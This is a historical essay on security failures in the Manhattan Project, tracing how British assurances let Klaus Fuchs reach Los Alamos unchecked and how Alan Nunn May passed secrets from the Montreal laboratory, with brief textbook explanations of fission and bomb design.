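# Allied weak links in Manhattan Project security, Soviet atomic espionage and the lessons for frontier AI

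## What was the Manhattan Project, and who shared its secrets?

The Manhattan Project was the programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 to the end of 1946 through the Manhattan Engineer District (MED), under General Leslie Groves. The United States supplied nearly all the money and factories, but Britain and Canada were partners. Britain had begun its own bomb research earlier, and from late 1943 it sent a group of scientists, the British Mission, to work inside the American project. Canada housed a joint laboratory with the British. The United States tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August.

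The Soviet Union was an ally against Germany and was not part of the project, but its intelligence services had sources inside it. The best known, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, came to America with the British Mission; others were American citizens. The first Soviet bomb, exploded in 1949, copied the design of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, concludes that the project's security officials kept the secret from Germany and Japan but were "less successful" against the Soviet Union.

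### Two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the right material is close together, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably in about a millionth of a second. The project found two suitable materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

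Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosion. The two are the same element, so ordinary chemistry cannot practicably separate them, and a plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their weight. In one method, gaseous diffusion, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and pump it against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 move about 0.4 per cent faster, so slightly more of them get through. Each barrier enriches the gas only very slightly, so the plant must repeat the step thousands of times to produce uranium fit for a bomb.

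Plutonium barely exists in nature, so bomb-makers have to produce it in a nuclear reactor (a "pile", in wartime language). Some of the uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can then extract because it is a different element. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one lump of uranium into another. In a plutonium bomb of this design, stray neutrons from the reactor-made plutonium would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart before much of the plutonium had reacted.

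Implosion solved that problem. The designers surrounded a ball of plutonium with high explosive and set it off at many points at once, so that the blast squeezed the ball inwards faster than any gun could bring two pieces together. The squeeze has to be very even, but an explosion spreads outwards from each detonator in a bulge, and a set of bulges would squash the ball out of shape. The designers corrected this with explosive lenses, blocks of faster and slower explosives that bend the blast wave, much as glass bends light, so that it reaches the whole surface of the ball at the same moment. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, credits the suggestion of lenses to James Tuck, one of the British scientists. Britain had therefore contributed to one of the secrets that most needed protection from its own carelessness.

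Stolen secrets were useful even to a country whose physicists might have reached the same ideas unaided, because much of the cost lay in finding out which ideas worked. The United States built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, because it could not tell in advance which would succeed. Gaseous diffusion proved far superior, and after the war America used almost nothing else. A rival who learned this early could skip the other two processes. This argument comes from *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study compiled by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The study is early and partisan, and Hansard (1951) records the British Prime Minister telling the House of Commons that he did not necessarily accept everything in it, but its logic on this point is hard to fault. A rival still needed ore, factories and years of engineering, but it could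 spend them on methods that the United States had already tested.

### The places

The uranium work began in universities. Scientists at Columbia University in New York developed gaseous diffusion, and the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California, under Ernest Lawrence, developed a rival process that sorted uranium atoms with powerful magnets. Both processes were used in full-scale plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the Army called the Clinton Engineer Works. The K-25 plant used gaseous diffusion, and the Y-12 plant used the electromagnetic process. A third area, X-10, held a reactor.

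The central site for plutonium research was the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, a cover name, under Arthur Compton. The big production reactors were at Hanford, in Washington State. A British and Canadian team in Montreal worked on a different kind of reactor, which used heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow its neutrons. From 1944 this work moved to a new site at Chalk River, Ontario.

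Scientists at Los Alamos, a laboratory on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the direction of J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Army fenced the laboratory, censored its mail and tried to keep its name out of the newspapers. Knowledge of both routes to bomb material came together there, because the designers had to know a good deal about the material they would receive.

### How Britain and Canada came in

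In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, predicted in a memorandum that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would explode. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, spent a year testing the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Churchill approved the work, and his government set up an office to run it under the cover name Tube Alloys. As Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

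The British shared the MAUD reports with Washington. Late in 1941 President Roosevelt ordered an all-out American programme, endorsed a complete exchange of information and proposed a joint project. The British were unenthusiastic. They thought they were ahead in the science, and according to Brown, imperial pride kept them from seeing how much the project would cost.

Within a year the positions had reversed. In August 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, proposed closer cooperation in writing. By then the US Army was taking charge, and the Americans probably no longer thought they needed Britain. The Army's security rules soon cut the exchange to little more than gaseous diffusion and heavy water. Groves, whom Brown calls Anglophobic, persuaded Roosevelt and his scientific advisers to keep the exchange narrow. American worries about how Britain would use the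 knowledge in business after the war also played a part, according to Piccolo (2023) in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*.

Britain considered building a bomb alone but found that it lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. The British were later staggered to learn that the American project was expected to cost more than one thousand million dollars in total, compared with British spending of about half a million pounds in 1943. Anderson feared that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" that should be traded without delay. Talks in London and Washington settled the quarrel over the summer, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943.

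In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without each other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what industrial benefit it would receive after the war. A fifth article set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, and set rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything. Scientists would exchange information fully with others working in the same section of the field. The committee would have to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and operation of the large plants.

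Canada did not sign the agreement. The treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists it as bilateral, and a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Churchill sent a copy in confidence to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. (The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mistakenly names King as a party.) Canada's formal role was one seat on the Combined Policy Committee, held by C. D. Howe.

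The agreement's third article bars each government from sharing information with outsiders, but nothing in the agreement restricts whom a government may employ or requires it to check their backgrounds first. That was a large gap in an arrangement whose purpose was to let one country's scientists work on another's secrets.

*Vetting* means making inquiries about a person before he or she receives access to secrets, and a *clearance* is the permission that follows. For the British scientists, the Manhattan Engineer District (MED) relied on an *assurance*, a partner's statement that its people have passed vetting, given without the evidence behind it. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the MED received written assurances from Britain and did not ask how the British had reached them, "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation".

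### The British Mission

James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in the partnership, decided that his colleagues would be most useful helping the Americans. Fakley counts 19 in the team at Los Alamos and about 35 with Lawrence at Berkeley. Another group worked on gaseous diffusion but had left that programme by the autumn of 1944. At Los Alamos, the British scientists joined existing groups rather than forming a separate section, and six of them became heads of joint groups. Most worked on implosion and the assembly of the bomb, and none joined the groups preparing plutonium.

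The "British" scientists included Frisch from Austria, Peierls and Fuchs from Germany, Joseph Rotblat from Poland and Boris Davison from Russia. Several had fled the Nazis. British and American investigators could not go to the countries where these refugees had grown up and ask about them.

Accounts differ on how much the project needed its British and Canadian scientists. Groves praised their contribution but said the United States could have managed without it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had good reason to regret the partnership in 1951, yet it reported that American scientists were almost unanimous that the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Fakley thinks there is no objective way to measure the contribution. The people making decisions in 1943 were in a hurry and short of physicists, so they highly valued gifted ones who could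 start at once.

### Who guarded the secret

The Manhattan Project's security force grew with the project. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives the fullest short account. In 1942 the Army's intelligence staff put Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, in charge of counterintelligence (detecting and stopping enemy spies). Lansdale built a small, partly hidden group inside the Pentagon. He visited the Army's regional commands and asked each to pick an officer who would bypass his own general and report directly to Lansdale. Lansdale reported to Groves.

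The MED meanwhile built its own intelligence section, which grew to eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. The officer in each office investigated cases and advised the local engineers on security. At the end of 1943 an Army reorganisation threatened to split the work among the regional commands, so Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the MED. It became a special detachment of the Counter Intelligence Corps, the Army's spy-catching branch, and Lansdale became Groves's personal assistant for security. By early 1944 Groves directly controlled nearly all of this work.

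The detachment investigated further when a routine check turned up something worrying or too little information. Scientists newly arrived from abroad were a typical case. But the project's leaders weighed any risk against what the person could contribute. Groves later said that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

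The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the country's main agency for catching spies, did not vet the project's staff. A standing jurisdiction agreement gave the Army responsibility for civilians under military control, and in April 1943 the Army and the FBI agreed that the FBI would not investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked. The FBI did not take over vetting atomic personnel until 1947, after the MED had closed.

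### Compartmentalisation

Groves put more faith in limiting what each person knew. Compartmentalisation meant, in his words, that each person was told "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Civilian managers had already applied this rule to research, and the Army extended it to almost everything. Managers cut up plant blueprints so that no single holder could see the whole, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up a written list of what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other and named the people who could share it.

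Many scientists hated compartmentalisation. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that the rule had delayed by eighteen months the discovery that uranium-235 could be obtained in the amounts needed for a bomb. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because of the policy. The British found that it gave the Americans a convenient excuse for withholding information. Groves believed it made people work better by keeping them to their own jobs. Szilard was a determined opponent and Groves was defending his own rule, so neither man's judgement of its effect on the work deserves much weight. The practice lasted, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* lists it among the methods that the project pioneered or refined for later secret programmes.

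Compartmentalisation kept the number of people who could do serious damage very small. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that, of roughly 200,000 participants, only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. But compartmentalisation could do little about those few hundred, because they needed the information for their work. A theorist working on implosion, for example, had to understand it. The project's protection against *insiders*, people who pass on or misuse what their authorised access gives them, depended mostly on having judged them correctly at the start.

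### Who wanted the secret

Two rival Soviet services looked for such people, and neither always knew what the other was doing. The NKVD was the civilian security service, and its foreign intelligence work passed to the NKGB in 1943 and later to the KGB. The GRU was the intelligence directorate of the Red Army's General Staff. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, the historian John Earl Haynes describes how the KGB's predecessors courted Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia, for several years and could not understand why such an ardent communist kept rejecting them. The GRU had recruited him first and told him to turn others away. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, Fuchs had case officers from both services at different times.

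Three governments held the secret, and each answered for its own people. The *weakest link* in such an arrangement is the participant through whom the secret is most likely to be lost, however well protected the others are. The British Mission, whose members the MED admitted on Britain's assurance, seems an obvious candidate but not the only one. Americans whom the MED had cleared itself also gave secrets away, some of them from inside Los Alamos. Who gave the secrets away, and why did the project let them in?

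## How did Klaus Fuchs reach Los Alamos without an American check?

Fuchs reached Los Alamos because the British told the Manhattan Engineer District (MED) that they had cleared him, and the MED accepted this without looking into his politics. Between 1941 and 1944 various people admitted him to a series of increasingly sensitive jobs, for reasons that mostly made sense at the time, but no official ever decided that a German communist should work on the implosion bomb. The British had weighed his politics in 1941, when there was little to steal.

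### What the British had on file

Fuchs was born near Frankfurt in 1911, the son of a Lutheran pastor who became a socialist and later a Quaker. As a student he joined the Social Democrats, who expelled him in 1932 after he offered to speak for the Communist candidate for president. He joined the Communist Party that year and became well known as a Communist at Kiel, where he spoke at public meetings and sometimes tried to disrupt Nazi meetings. After Hitler took power, he hid in a comrade's flat in Berlin for five months and reached England in September 1933. He took a doctorate in physics at Bristol, then moved to Edinburgh to work under Max Born, another German refugee.

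Early British records made Fuchs look less radical than he was. He applied to become a British subject in August 1939, but war broke out before officials had processed the application. When the authorities began classifying enemy aliens, Born supplied a reference describing Fuchs as an anti-Nazi who had belonged to the Social Democratic Party from 1930 to 1932. This was accurate but omitted that Fuchs had then joined the Communist Party.

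In June 1940 the police detained him anyway, and the government sent him to the Isle of Man and then to Canada. In a camp in Quebec he joined a communist discussion group run by Hans Kahle, a German party member who had fought in Spain. Born lobbied for his release, and on Christmas Day 1940 Fuchs and Kahle boarded the same ship back to Britain. Britain had interned Fuchs because of his nationality and released him because a respected physicist wanted him back, so neither decision was a judgement on his politics.

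According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the British government knew by 1941 that the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had named Fuchs as a communist. The accusation was true, but the government had no way of checking it, and a Gestapo accusation against a refugee from the Nazis was easy to discount.

Questioning his colleagues would probably not have revealed Fuchs's politics. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had known Fuchs at Bristol in 1934. In FBI interviews after Fuchs's arrest, Bethe recalled that many of the young physicists there met to talk politics and seemed well to the left, but that Fuchs never took part. Fuchs later confessed that he had mixed mainly with Marxists during his years in England before the war. Both accounts may be honest, because Fuchs kept his politics from the people an investigator would most likely have questioned.

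### Why Britain cleared him

In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British bomb effort, asked Fuchs to join him at Birmingham University. Peierls needed a theorist, but most British physicists already had war work. Fuchs accepted without knowing what the job was.

Fuchs received his clearance despite the concerns of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and Peierls vouched for his trustworthiness, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study based on MI5's files. Peierls was well placed to judge Fuchs as a physicist, and soon came to know him well personally because Fuchs lodged with his family in Birmingham. But he had no special means of finding out whether his assistant would obey the Communist Party, and Peierls also wanted to hire him.

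Kassimeris and Price found that a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs, not only Fuchs, received wartime clearances that the authorities would have refused in peacetime, because winning the war came first. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the espionage blog Coldspur, goes further and claims that the Ministry of Aircraft Production admitted in 1941 that it had no qualms about recruiting a communist. A blog is weak evidence for what a ministry said, but the claim fits Kassimeris and Price's finding.

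The British decision to clear Fuchs was at least defensible given what they knew in 1941. There was no bomb or factory, and no certainty that either was possible. Germany was the enemy, and a man whom the Gestapo had denounced seemed unlikely to help it. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Soviets were on Britain's side. The British accepted a known risk in return for scarce talent, which at that stage they were using for calculations about how to separate uranium. But the clearance remained in force after the circumstances that had justified it changed.

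Fuchs became a British subject on 31 July 1942, despite wartime restrictions on naturalisation. He also signed a declaration under the Official Secrets Act. Naturalisation revealed nothing new about his loyalties, but he was no longer officially an enemy alien, which would matter a good deal when he went to America.

### He was probably already a spy

Fuchs began helping the Soviet Union at about this time, though accounts differ on the date. *Klaus Fuchs*, MI5's short history of the case, puts his first approach in late 1941. The National Archives says he volunteered in 1942. If MI5 is right, Fuchs was already a Soviet source when Britain granted him nationality.

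Fuchs approached the Soviets on his own initiative. He wrote in his confession that when he learned what the Birmingham work was for, he "decided to inform Russia". He went to Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German economist who had helped to organise the German Communist Party in Britain. Kuczynski put him in touch with Simon Kremer, who worked for the Soviet military attaché in London and belonged to the GRU.

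After three meetings, the GRU gave Fuchs a courier so that he would not have to invent reasons to travel to London. The courier was Kuczynski's sister Ursula, a major in Soviet military intelligence with years of experience in the Far East. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes her as recalling that they never spent more than half an hour together. She said two minutes would have been enough to hand over the material, but a short walk looked less suspicious than parting at once. She also remembered how precious it was, in such isolation, to meet another German comrade.

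Fuchs later said that he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. At first he tried to pass on only the results of his own work. He took small sums for expenses, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that money was not an important inducement for him. An investigator looking for debts or unexplained spending would have found nothing useful. The one real warning sign was his communism, which the British had already considered and decided to accept.

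### What the assurance said

After the Quebec Agreement, Peierls took a small team to New York to help with gaseous diffusion. Fuchs was an obvious choice, because he and Peierls had already done important work together on separating uranium. He started in New York in December 1943. The British government kept paying his salary for at least most of his time in America.

According to an FBI memorandum compiled after the bureau's agents questioned Fuchs in London in 1950, the British Supply Mission in North America had assured General Groves that British security had cleared every member of the British Mission before they traveled. The Manhattan Engineer District (MED) let Fuchs work on the project because of that assurance. It never asked the FBI to investigate him or any other member of the British Mission.

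The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes the promise a little differently, saying that Britain gave written assurances that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy. That is a stronger claim than saying the security service had cleared him, because a man can be cleared despite many doubts if somebody with authority has weighed them and decided to go ahead. British clearance in 1941 had been a judgement that Fuchs was worth the risk. Groves took it to mean more than that. On the day the news of the arrest broke in 1950, he said that the British government had vouched for the "responsibility, discretion, and loyalty" of every member of the Mission.

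MI5's reservations about Fuchs could not affect an American decision unless somebody passed them on or asked about them. The MED did not ask, so it could not distinguish Fuchs from a colleague whom nobody had ever doubted, because the same assurance covered both.

The FBI asked about the personnel of the British Mission, and on 28 March 1944 the MED gave it Fuchs's name in reply. By then he had been at work for more than three months. Under its 1943 agreement with the Army, the bureau could not investigate him unless asked, and the MED, which had the authority to act, made no request.

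Groves did not accept every British assurance without complaint. Stan Norris, his biographer, mentions in a reader's comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, that Groves "crossed swords" with W. L. Webster over background checks on certain members of the Mission. Webster was the official at the British Central Scientific Office in Washington who processed members of the Mission into the project. Norris does not name the disputed members in the comment. The quarrel shows that Groves knew he could challenge an assurance if he chose to.

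### What an American check might have found

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that nobody could have investigated Fuchs thoroughly, because he had spent most of his life in Germany. He did spend his youth there, but the committee overlooked his family in Massachusetts.

Fuchs's sister Kristel had settled in Cambridge, near Boston, in 1938. Her husband, Robert Heineman, had been a member of the Communist Party there, as the FBI told British intelligence in September 1949. Fuchs spent Christmas 1943 with the couple, within weeks of arriving in the country. An American investigator could have found this out without getting into Kiel, by asking Fuchs whether he had relatives in the United States and then looking them up.

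The discovery might not have kept him out, because having a communist brother-in-law was weak evidence against Fuchs himself. Groves was also willing to take chances on people he needed. In November 1946 he wrote to David Lilienthal, who was about to take over the atomic programme, that he had cleared certain individuals despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". Wellerstein, who prints the letter, reads it partly as an attempt to pass responsibility to Lilienthal, but there is no reason to doubt the admission. Groves might well have responded to an unfavourable report on Fuchs by keeping him and having him watched. Surveillance alone could have been valuable, because Fuchs was about to start meeting a Soviet courier in New York.

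### The man Groves did interview

Groves could take a close interest in a member of the British Mission when something in the man's papers bothered him. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people who had learned to make bombs to carry that knowledge around the world after the war. Wellerstein, citing Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, writes that Groves overlooked the refusal only after James Chadwick, the head of the Mission, had intervened and Groves had interviewed Rotblat himself.

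The interview was cursory. Norris found in Groves's appointment book that Webster brought Rotblat and another British scientist to Groves's Washington office at 8:30 a.m. on 25 February 1944, and that by 8:45 Groves was on the telephone to a subordinate in New York. Still, Groves had met the two men in person, which was more than an exchange of papers between governments.

The same was unlikely to happen to Fuchs on that ground, because he had been a British subject for a year and a half. Groves had also already sat in meetings with him. Karl Cohen, the American theorist who was Fuchs's counterpart in New York, told the FBI that both men attended a series of conferences on the diffusion plant in December 1943 and January 1944.

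A scientist's nationality was a sensible guide to where he would live after the war, but it was nearly useless for telling whether he was passing on information during it. The nationality test seems to have worked against Rotblat twice. He left the project in December 1944, and the usual account is that he resigned on grounds of conscience once he knew that Germany had no bomb. Brown argues that Chadwick also had a reason to push him out. The British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists in Canada who wanted to return to Paris, and Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone who was not British from the Mission. By then Fuchs, a naturalised British subject, had been at Los Alamos for four months.

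### New York: one process, thoroughly known

The New York job gave Fuchs a deep but narrow view of the project. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy counted him among only three British scientists with access to every phase of the gaseous diffusion work at Columbia University. He also dealt with Kellex, the company designing the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge. Manson Benedict of Kellex told the FBI he had met Fuchs about eight times, always to discuss the design of the process.

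When Fuchs crossed the Atlantic, the GRU handed him over to its civilian rival, the NKGB. His new courier was Harry Gold, whom he knew as "Raymond". They met several times in the first half of 1944, and Fuchs gave Gold information, mainly about gaseous diffusion. In June a paper by Fuchs reached Soviet intelligence. Five years later it helped the FBI identify him.

According to the writer Brian Cathcart, Fuchs still did not know in the summer of 1944 about the implosion design, the possibility of making a bomb from plutonium, or the reactors at Hanford, so he could not tell Gold about them. Compartmentalisation worked on Fuchs until his transfer to Los Alamos. In more than half a year on the project, he had learned little of importance outside his own section, despite his excellent scientific judgement.

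### The transfer that Chadwick tried to prevent

By July 1944 the British work in New York was winding down, and Chadwick had to decide what to do with the people there. On 14 July he explained his thinking in a secret letter to Peierls, who had already gone to Los Alamos to lead a group on implosion. Cathcart found the letter in the British archives, and it is published as *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs* (Chadwick, 1944).

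Chadwick wanted Fuchs back in England because Britain would need his knowledge if it went on with any kind of diffusion plant. Frank Kearton, an engineer in the New York team, strongly agreed. Fuchs also agreed, telling Chadwick that he could make a special contribution in England, whereas at Los Alamos he would be one of many and make no real difference.

Chadwick felt that he would have to let Fuchs go if Los Alamos requested him and Groves approved, because holding back a physicist for British work that could have no bearing on the war would cause "great resentment" among the Americans. He therefore tried to prevent the request. He asked Peierls to make sure, "by suggestion rather than direct action", that Bethe did not ask for Fuchs and that, if Groves inquired, Bethe would reply that Fuchs would not be specially useful.

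The plan failed, and on 11 August the MED notified the FBI that Fuchs was moving to Los Alamos. (The US Atomic Energy Commission later gave the date as December 1944, but the notice from the time is better evidence.) Cathcart found no explanation for the failure beyond Peierls's remark to London that the decision had been "difficult".

In the letter, Chadwick considered the needs of a future British programme, the goodwill of the Americans and the best use of a good theorist. He does not mention security in the published text, although he was discussing whether to send Fuchs to Los Alamos. He had no obvious reason to raise it, since everyone in Washington considered Fuchs cleared and saw the move as a staffing problem. The MED treated it the same way, reporting the move to the FBI and again asking for no investigation. Fuchs's clearance, which MI5 had disliked in 1941, was for theoretical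 work in Birmingham, but it now gave him access to the design of the bomb.

Cathcart offers several possible reasons why Fuchs, a Soviet spy, tried to avoid Los Alamos. Fuchs may have meant what he said, since he did not know that any exciting physics remained to be done on the bomb itself. He may have feared that he could not get information out. Or he may have had enough of spying for the moment. Cathcart finds this last explanation tempting and points to the repeated hesitations Fuchs described in his confession, but it remains a guess. The episode is evidence against the idea that Soviet intelligence steered Fuchs into Los Alamos, since he went there because his side lost an ordinary argument over manpower.

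Fuchs's Soviet controllers were not sure where he had gone. He had warned Gold that he might be posted to New Mexico, but Gold heard "Mexico". Fuchs then left without telling him. He telephoned his sister on the way, and the NKGB learned of the move through her. A Soviet message of 16 November 1944 reported that Fuchs, now code-named "Charles", was at "Camp 2" (Los Alamos) and had not left for "the Island" (Britain).

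### What Los Alamos opened to him

Fuchs joined Bethe's Theoretical Physics Division and worked mainly on implosion. He also developed ways to calculate how much energy a runaway mass of fissile material would release, and he wrote a report on blast waves that physicists still regard as a classic. He attended the test in New Mexico in July 1945. Bethe called him one of the most valuable men in the division.

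His access went well beyond his own work. Bethe said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". Fuchs was not assigned to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that then existed only as an idea, but he could read any document about it and understood the principles. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, confirmed in a letter that the British Mission had access to all information and reports, even in areas where it played no direct part. Fuchs hardly had to steal anything at Los Alamos, because his colleagues had already given it to him. This largely explains why his transfer from New York, where the rules had confined him to one process, was such a disaster.

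Victor Weisskopf, another theorist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could be most useful to Soviet scientists by telling them which lines of research to ignore. He thought only a highly skilled scientist could have understood the information from a spoken account, but several pages of notes would have been enough to convey how the bomb was built. Fuchs gave Gold both written material and spoken reports.

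For some months Fuchs had nobody to give it to, because he did not see Gold again until February 1945, when he visited his sister in Massachusetts. Gold later met him in Santa Fe, near Los Alamos, and carried the papers back to New York, where he handed them to Anatoli Yakovlev, who worked under cover as a Soviet vice-consul. Through this chain Fuchs delivered written material that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes as extensive quantitative data on gaseous diffusion and the weapons work. The value of this material to the Soviet programme is much disputed.

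Fuchs's colleagues noticed nothing, and it is hard to see what they should have noticed. He had a reputation for following the security rules scrupulously. Bethe did not recall him ever trying to draw out confidential information, and added that he hardly needed to, since he knew as much as anyone. Martin Deutsch, a physicist who often had Fuchs to his home, told the FBI that scientists at Los Alamos had argued over whether to inform the Russians about the bomb, if necessary without Washington's permission. He remembered almost everyone joining in, and Fuchs was the only man he could name who said nothing. Weisskopf, however, remembered that when Peierls criticised the Russians, Fuchs would sometimes reply that there was another side to it. Many people said as much about a wartime ally, so a security officer who relied on such remarks would have had to suspect many other scientists too.

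### The 1947 visit

Fuchs left North America on 29 June 1946 and soon became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research establishment. He stayed in contact with Soviet intelligence, with interruptions, until 1949. He could now report on British work as well as what he had learned at Los Alamos, including ideas for improved bombs. By his own account, he had begun to doubt Soviet policy and was no longer sure he could hand over everything he knew.

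Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, distrusted Fuchs and took his concerns to MI5 late in 1946. MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, and he kept his job. According to Kassimeris and Price, the watchers missed his espionage because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers.

The FBI memorandum records how Fuchs was cleared to return to the United States in 1947. On 22 October an official of the British Commonwealth Scientific Office in Washington wrote to request the clearance from Carroll Wilson, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had replaced the MED at the start of the year. Wilson granted it by letter on 7 November, and Fuchs landed in New York four days later. The FBI found no record that the Commission had submitted his name for an investigation, or even for a search of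 the bureau's files.

This decision is harder to excuse than the wartime ones. In 1943 the project was racing against Germany, Russia was an ally, and the Army had shut the FBI out. None of this was still true. A British court had sent Alan Nunn May, another physicist from the British programme, to prison in 1946 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The new Atomic Energy Act also required the FBI to investigate everyone who was to see restricted data. The Act allowed people whom the MED had already admitted to keep their access during an investigation. The FBI read this to mean that the Commission could rely on Fuchs's old clearance but had to request an investigation immediately.

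When the FBI asked about the Commission's policy in February 1950, Wilson replied that the Commission accepted British and Canadian clearances of their own people "just as they accept ours". The FBI could not recall any case in which the Commission had asked it to check a British or Canadian scientist. Relying on the old MED clearance would not have helped Wilson, because the MED had taken Britain's word without any American inquiry. The FBI also does not mention any warning from the British that MI5 had been watching Fuchs earlier that year.

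Fuchs had come for a conference on declassification, where delegates from the three wartime partners were to make sure that each was applying the same rules about which atomic secrets could now be published. He was there to help Britain interpret the rules. Afterwards the Commission let him visit the Argonne laboratory near Chicago for talks limited to non-secret science. He also went to see old friends from Los Alamos, including Bethe and Richard Feynman at Cornell University and Weisskopf and Deutsch in Massachusetts.

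A year later, at a Christmas party at the Peierls home in England in 1948, Deutsch asked whether the British were having any trouble with the extreme left. After Fuchs's arrest, he told the FBI that somebody at the party had replied that Fuchs had been found to have belonged to the German Communist Party before the war, and that British security was looking into it. Deutsch was surprised. He had heard nothing of Fuchs's politics before, although the British government had known of the Gestapo's report for seven years. The inquiry that caught Fuchs began in 1949, with Soviet cables that American codebreakers had deciphered.

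## What leaked through the Montreal laboratory and the British government?

Fuchs was not the first Soviet source in the British programme, or the first to go to prison. By the time he reached Los Alamos in August 1944, Soviet intelligence had been receiving British atomic papers for more than two years. Some came from scientists in Cambridge and others from people in London offices who had no training in physics. More would come from Montreal.

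### Alan Nunn May

Alan Nunn May was born in England, so his past was not out of reach in an enemy country, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said Fuchs's was. He came from a modest family, won a scholarship to Cambridge in 1930 and took his doctorate at the university's Cavendish Laboratory under James Chadwick, who later led the British Mission.

*The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009), a study based largely on MI5's files, found that MI5 first noticed May in February 1938, when he was a delegate at a political conference and someone saw him at a Communist Party meeting in a nearby pub. He belonged to the party, and some of his colleagues apparently knew.

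May joined Tube Alloys at the Cavendish in the spring of 1942, and British intelligence cleared him. It either missed the note about the pub or thought it unimportant. Communist Party membership was legal, and the government was employing better-known communists. When officials hired the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1939, Sir John Anderson, later the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, told them he did not care if Bernal was "as red as the fires of hell". Brown notes that MI5 never detected a leak from Bernal.

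In January 1943 May moved to the joint laboratory in Montreal, where he became a senior member of the nuclear physics division. He sat on two committees that received secret reports on how to produce and use uranium. But the Montreal scientists were designing a reactor and knew little about the bomb.

### May's visits to Chicago

The Americans already had working reactors at the Argonne Laboratory near Chicago, a branch of the Metallurgical Laboratory. Montreal's physicists worked in the same field, so under the Quebec Agreement they had a legitimate reason to go there. General Groves approved May's first visit, in January 1944, and met him during the trip.

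Groves listed May's visits in a March 1946 letter to a senator, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted. May first came on 8 January 1944, with twelve colleagues, for discussions. He returned for two weeks in April to work on a minor experiment, and again around the end of August to discuss how to build and run reactors. From 25 September to 30 October he worked with American scientists in what Groves called a highly secret and important new field. The committee counts three visits, probably because Groves called the last one May's third, but Groves's dates and MI5's record both show four.

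Groves told the senator that checking the basis for a British clearance was neither practicable nor customary. May was by then under arrest, and MI5 had had the report from the pub for eight years, but Groves added that he was sure British intelligence had found no sign of disloyalty.

By October 1944 May had spent more time at the Argonne than any other British physicist and had probably learned about some of the problems with the first production reactor at Hanford. Groves did not suspect him, but disliked one visitor knowing so much. In December he asked Chadwick to reconsider the arrangement, and the following spring he refused May another month in Chicago. This compartmentalisation limited the damage from a spy whom nobody had identified, but it came after May had learned most of what there was to learn.

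Chadwick responded by asking May, and reported to Groves on 20 January 1945 that May said he had picked up nothing about Hanford. Groves's note of the meeting also records Chadwick's assurance that May was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". Chadwick was vouching for a physicist whose politics he could not test, as Peierls had done with Fuchs.

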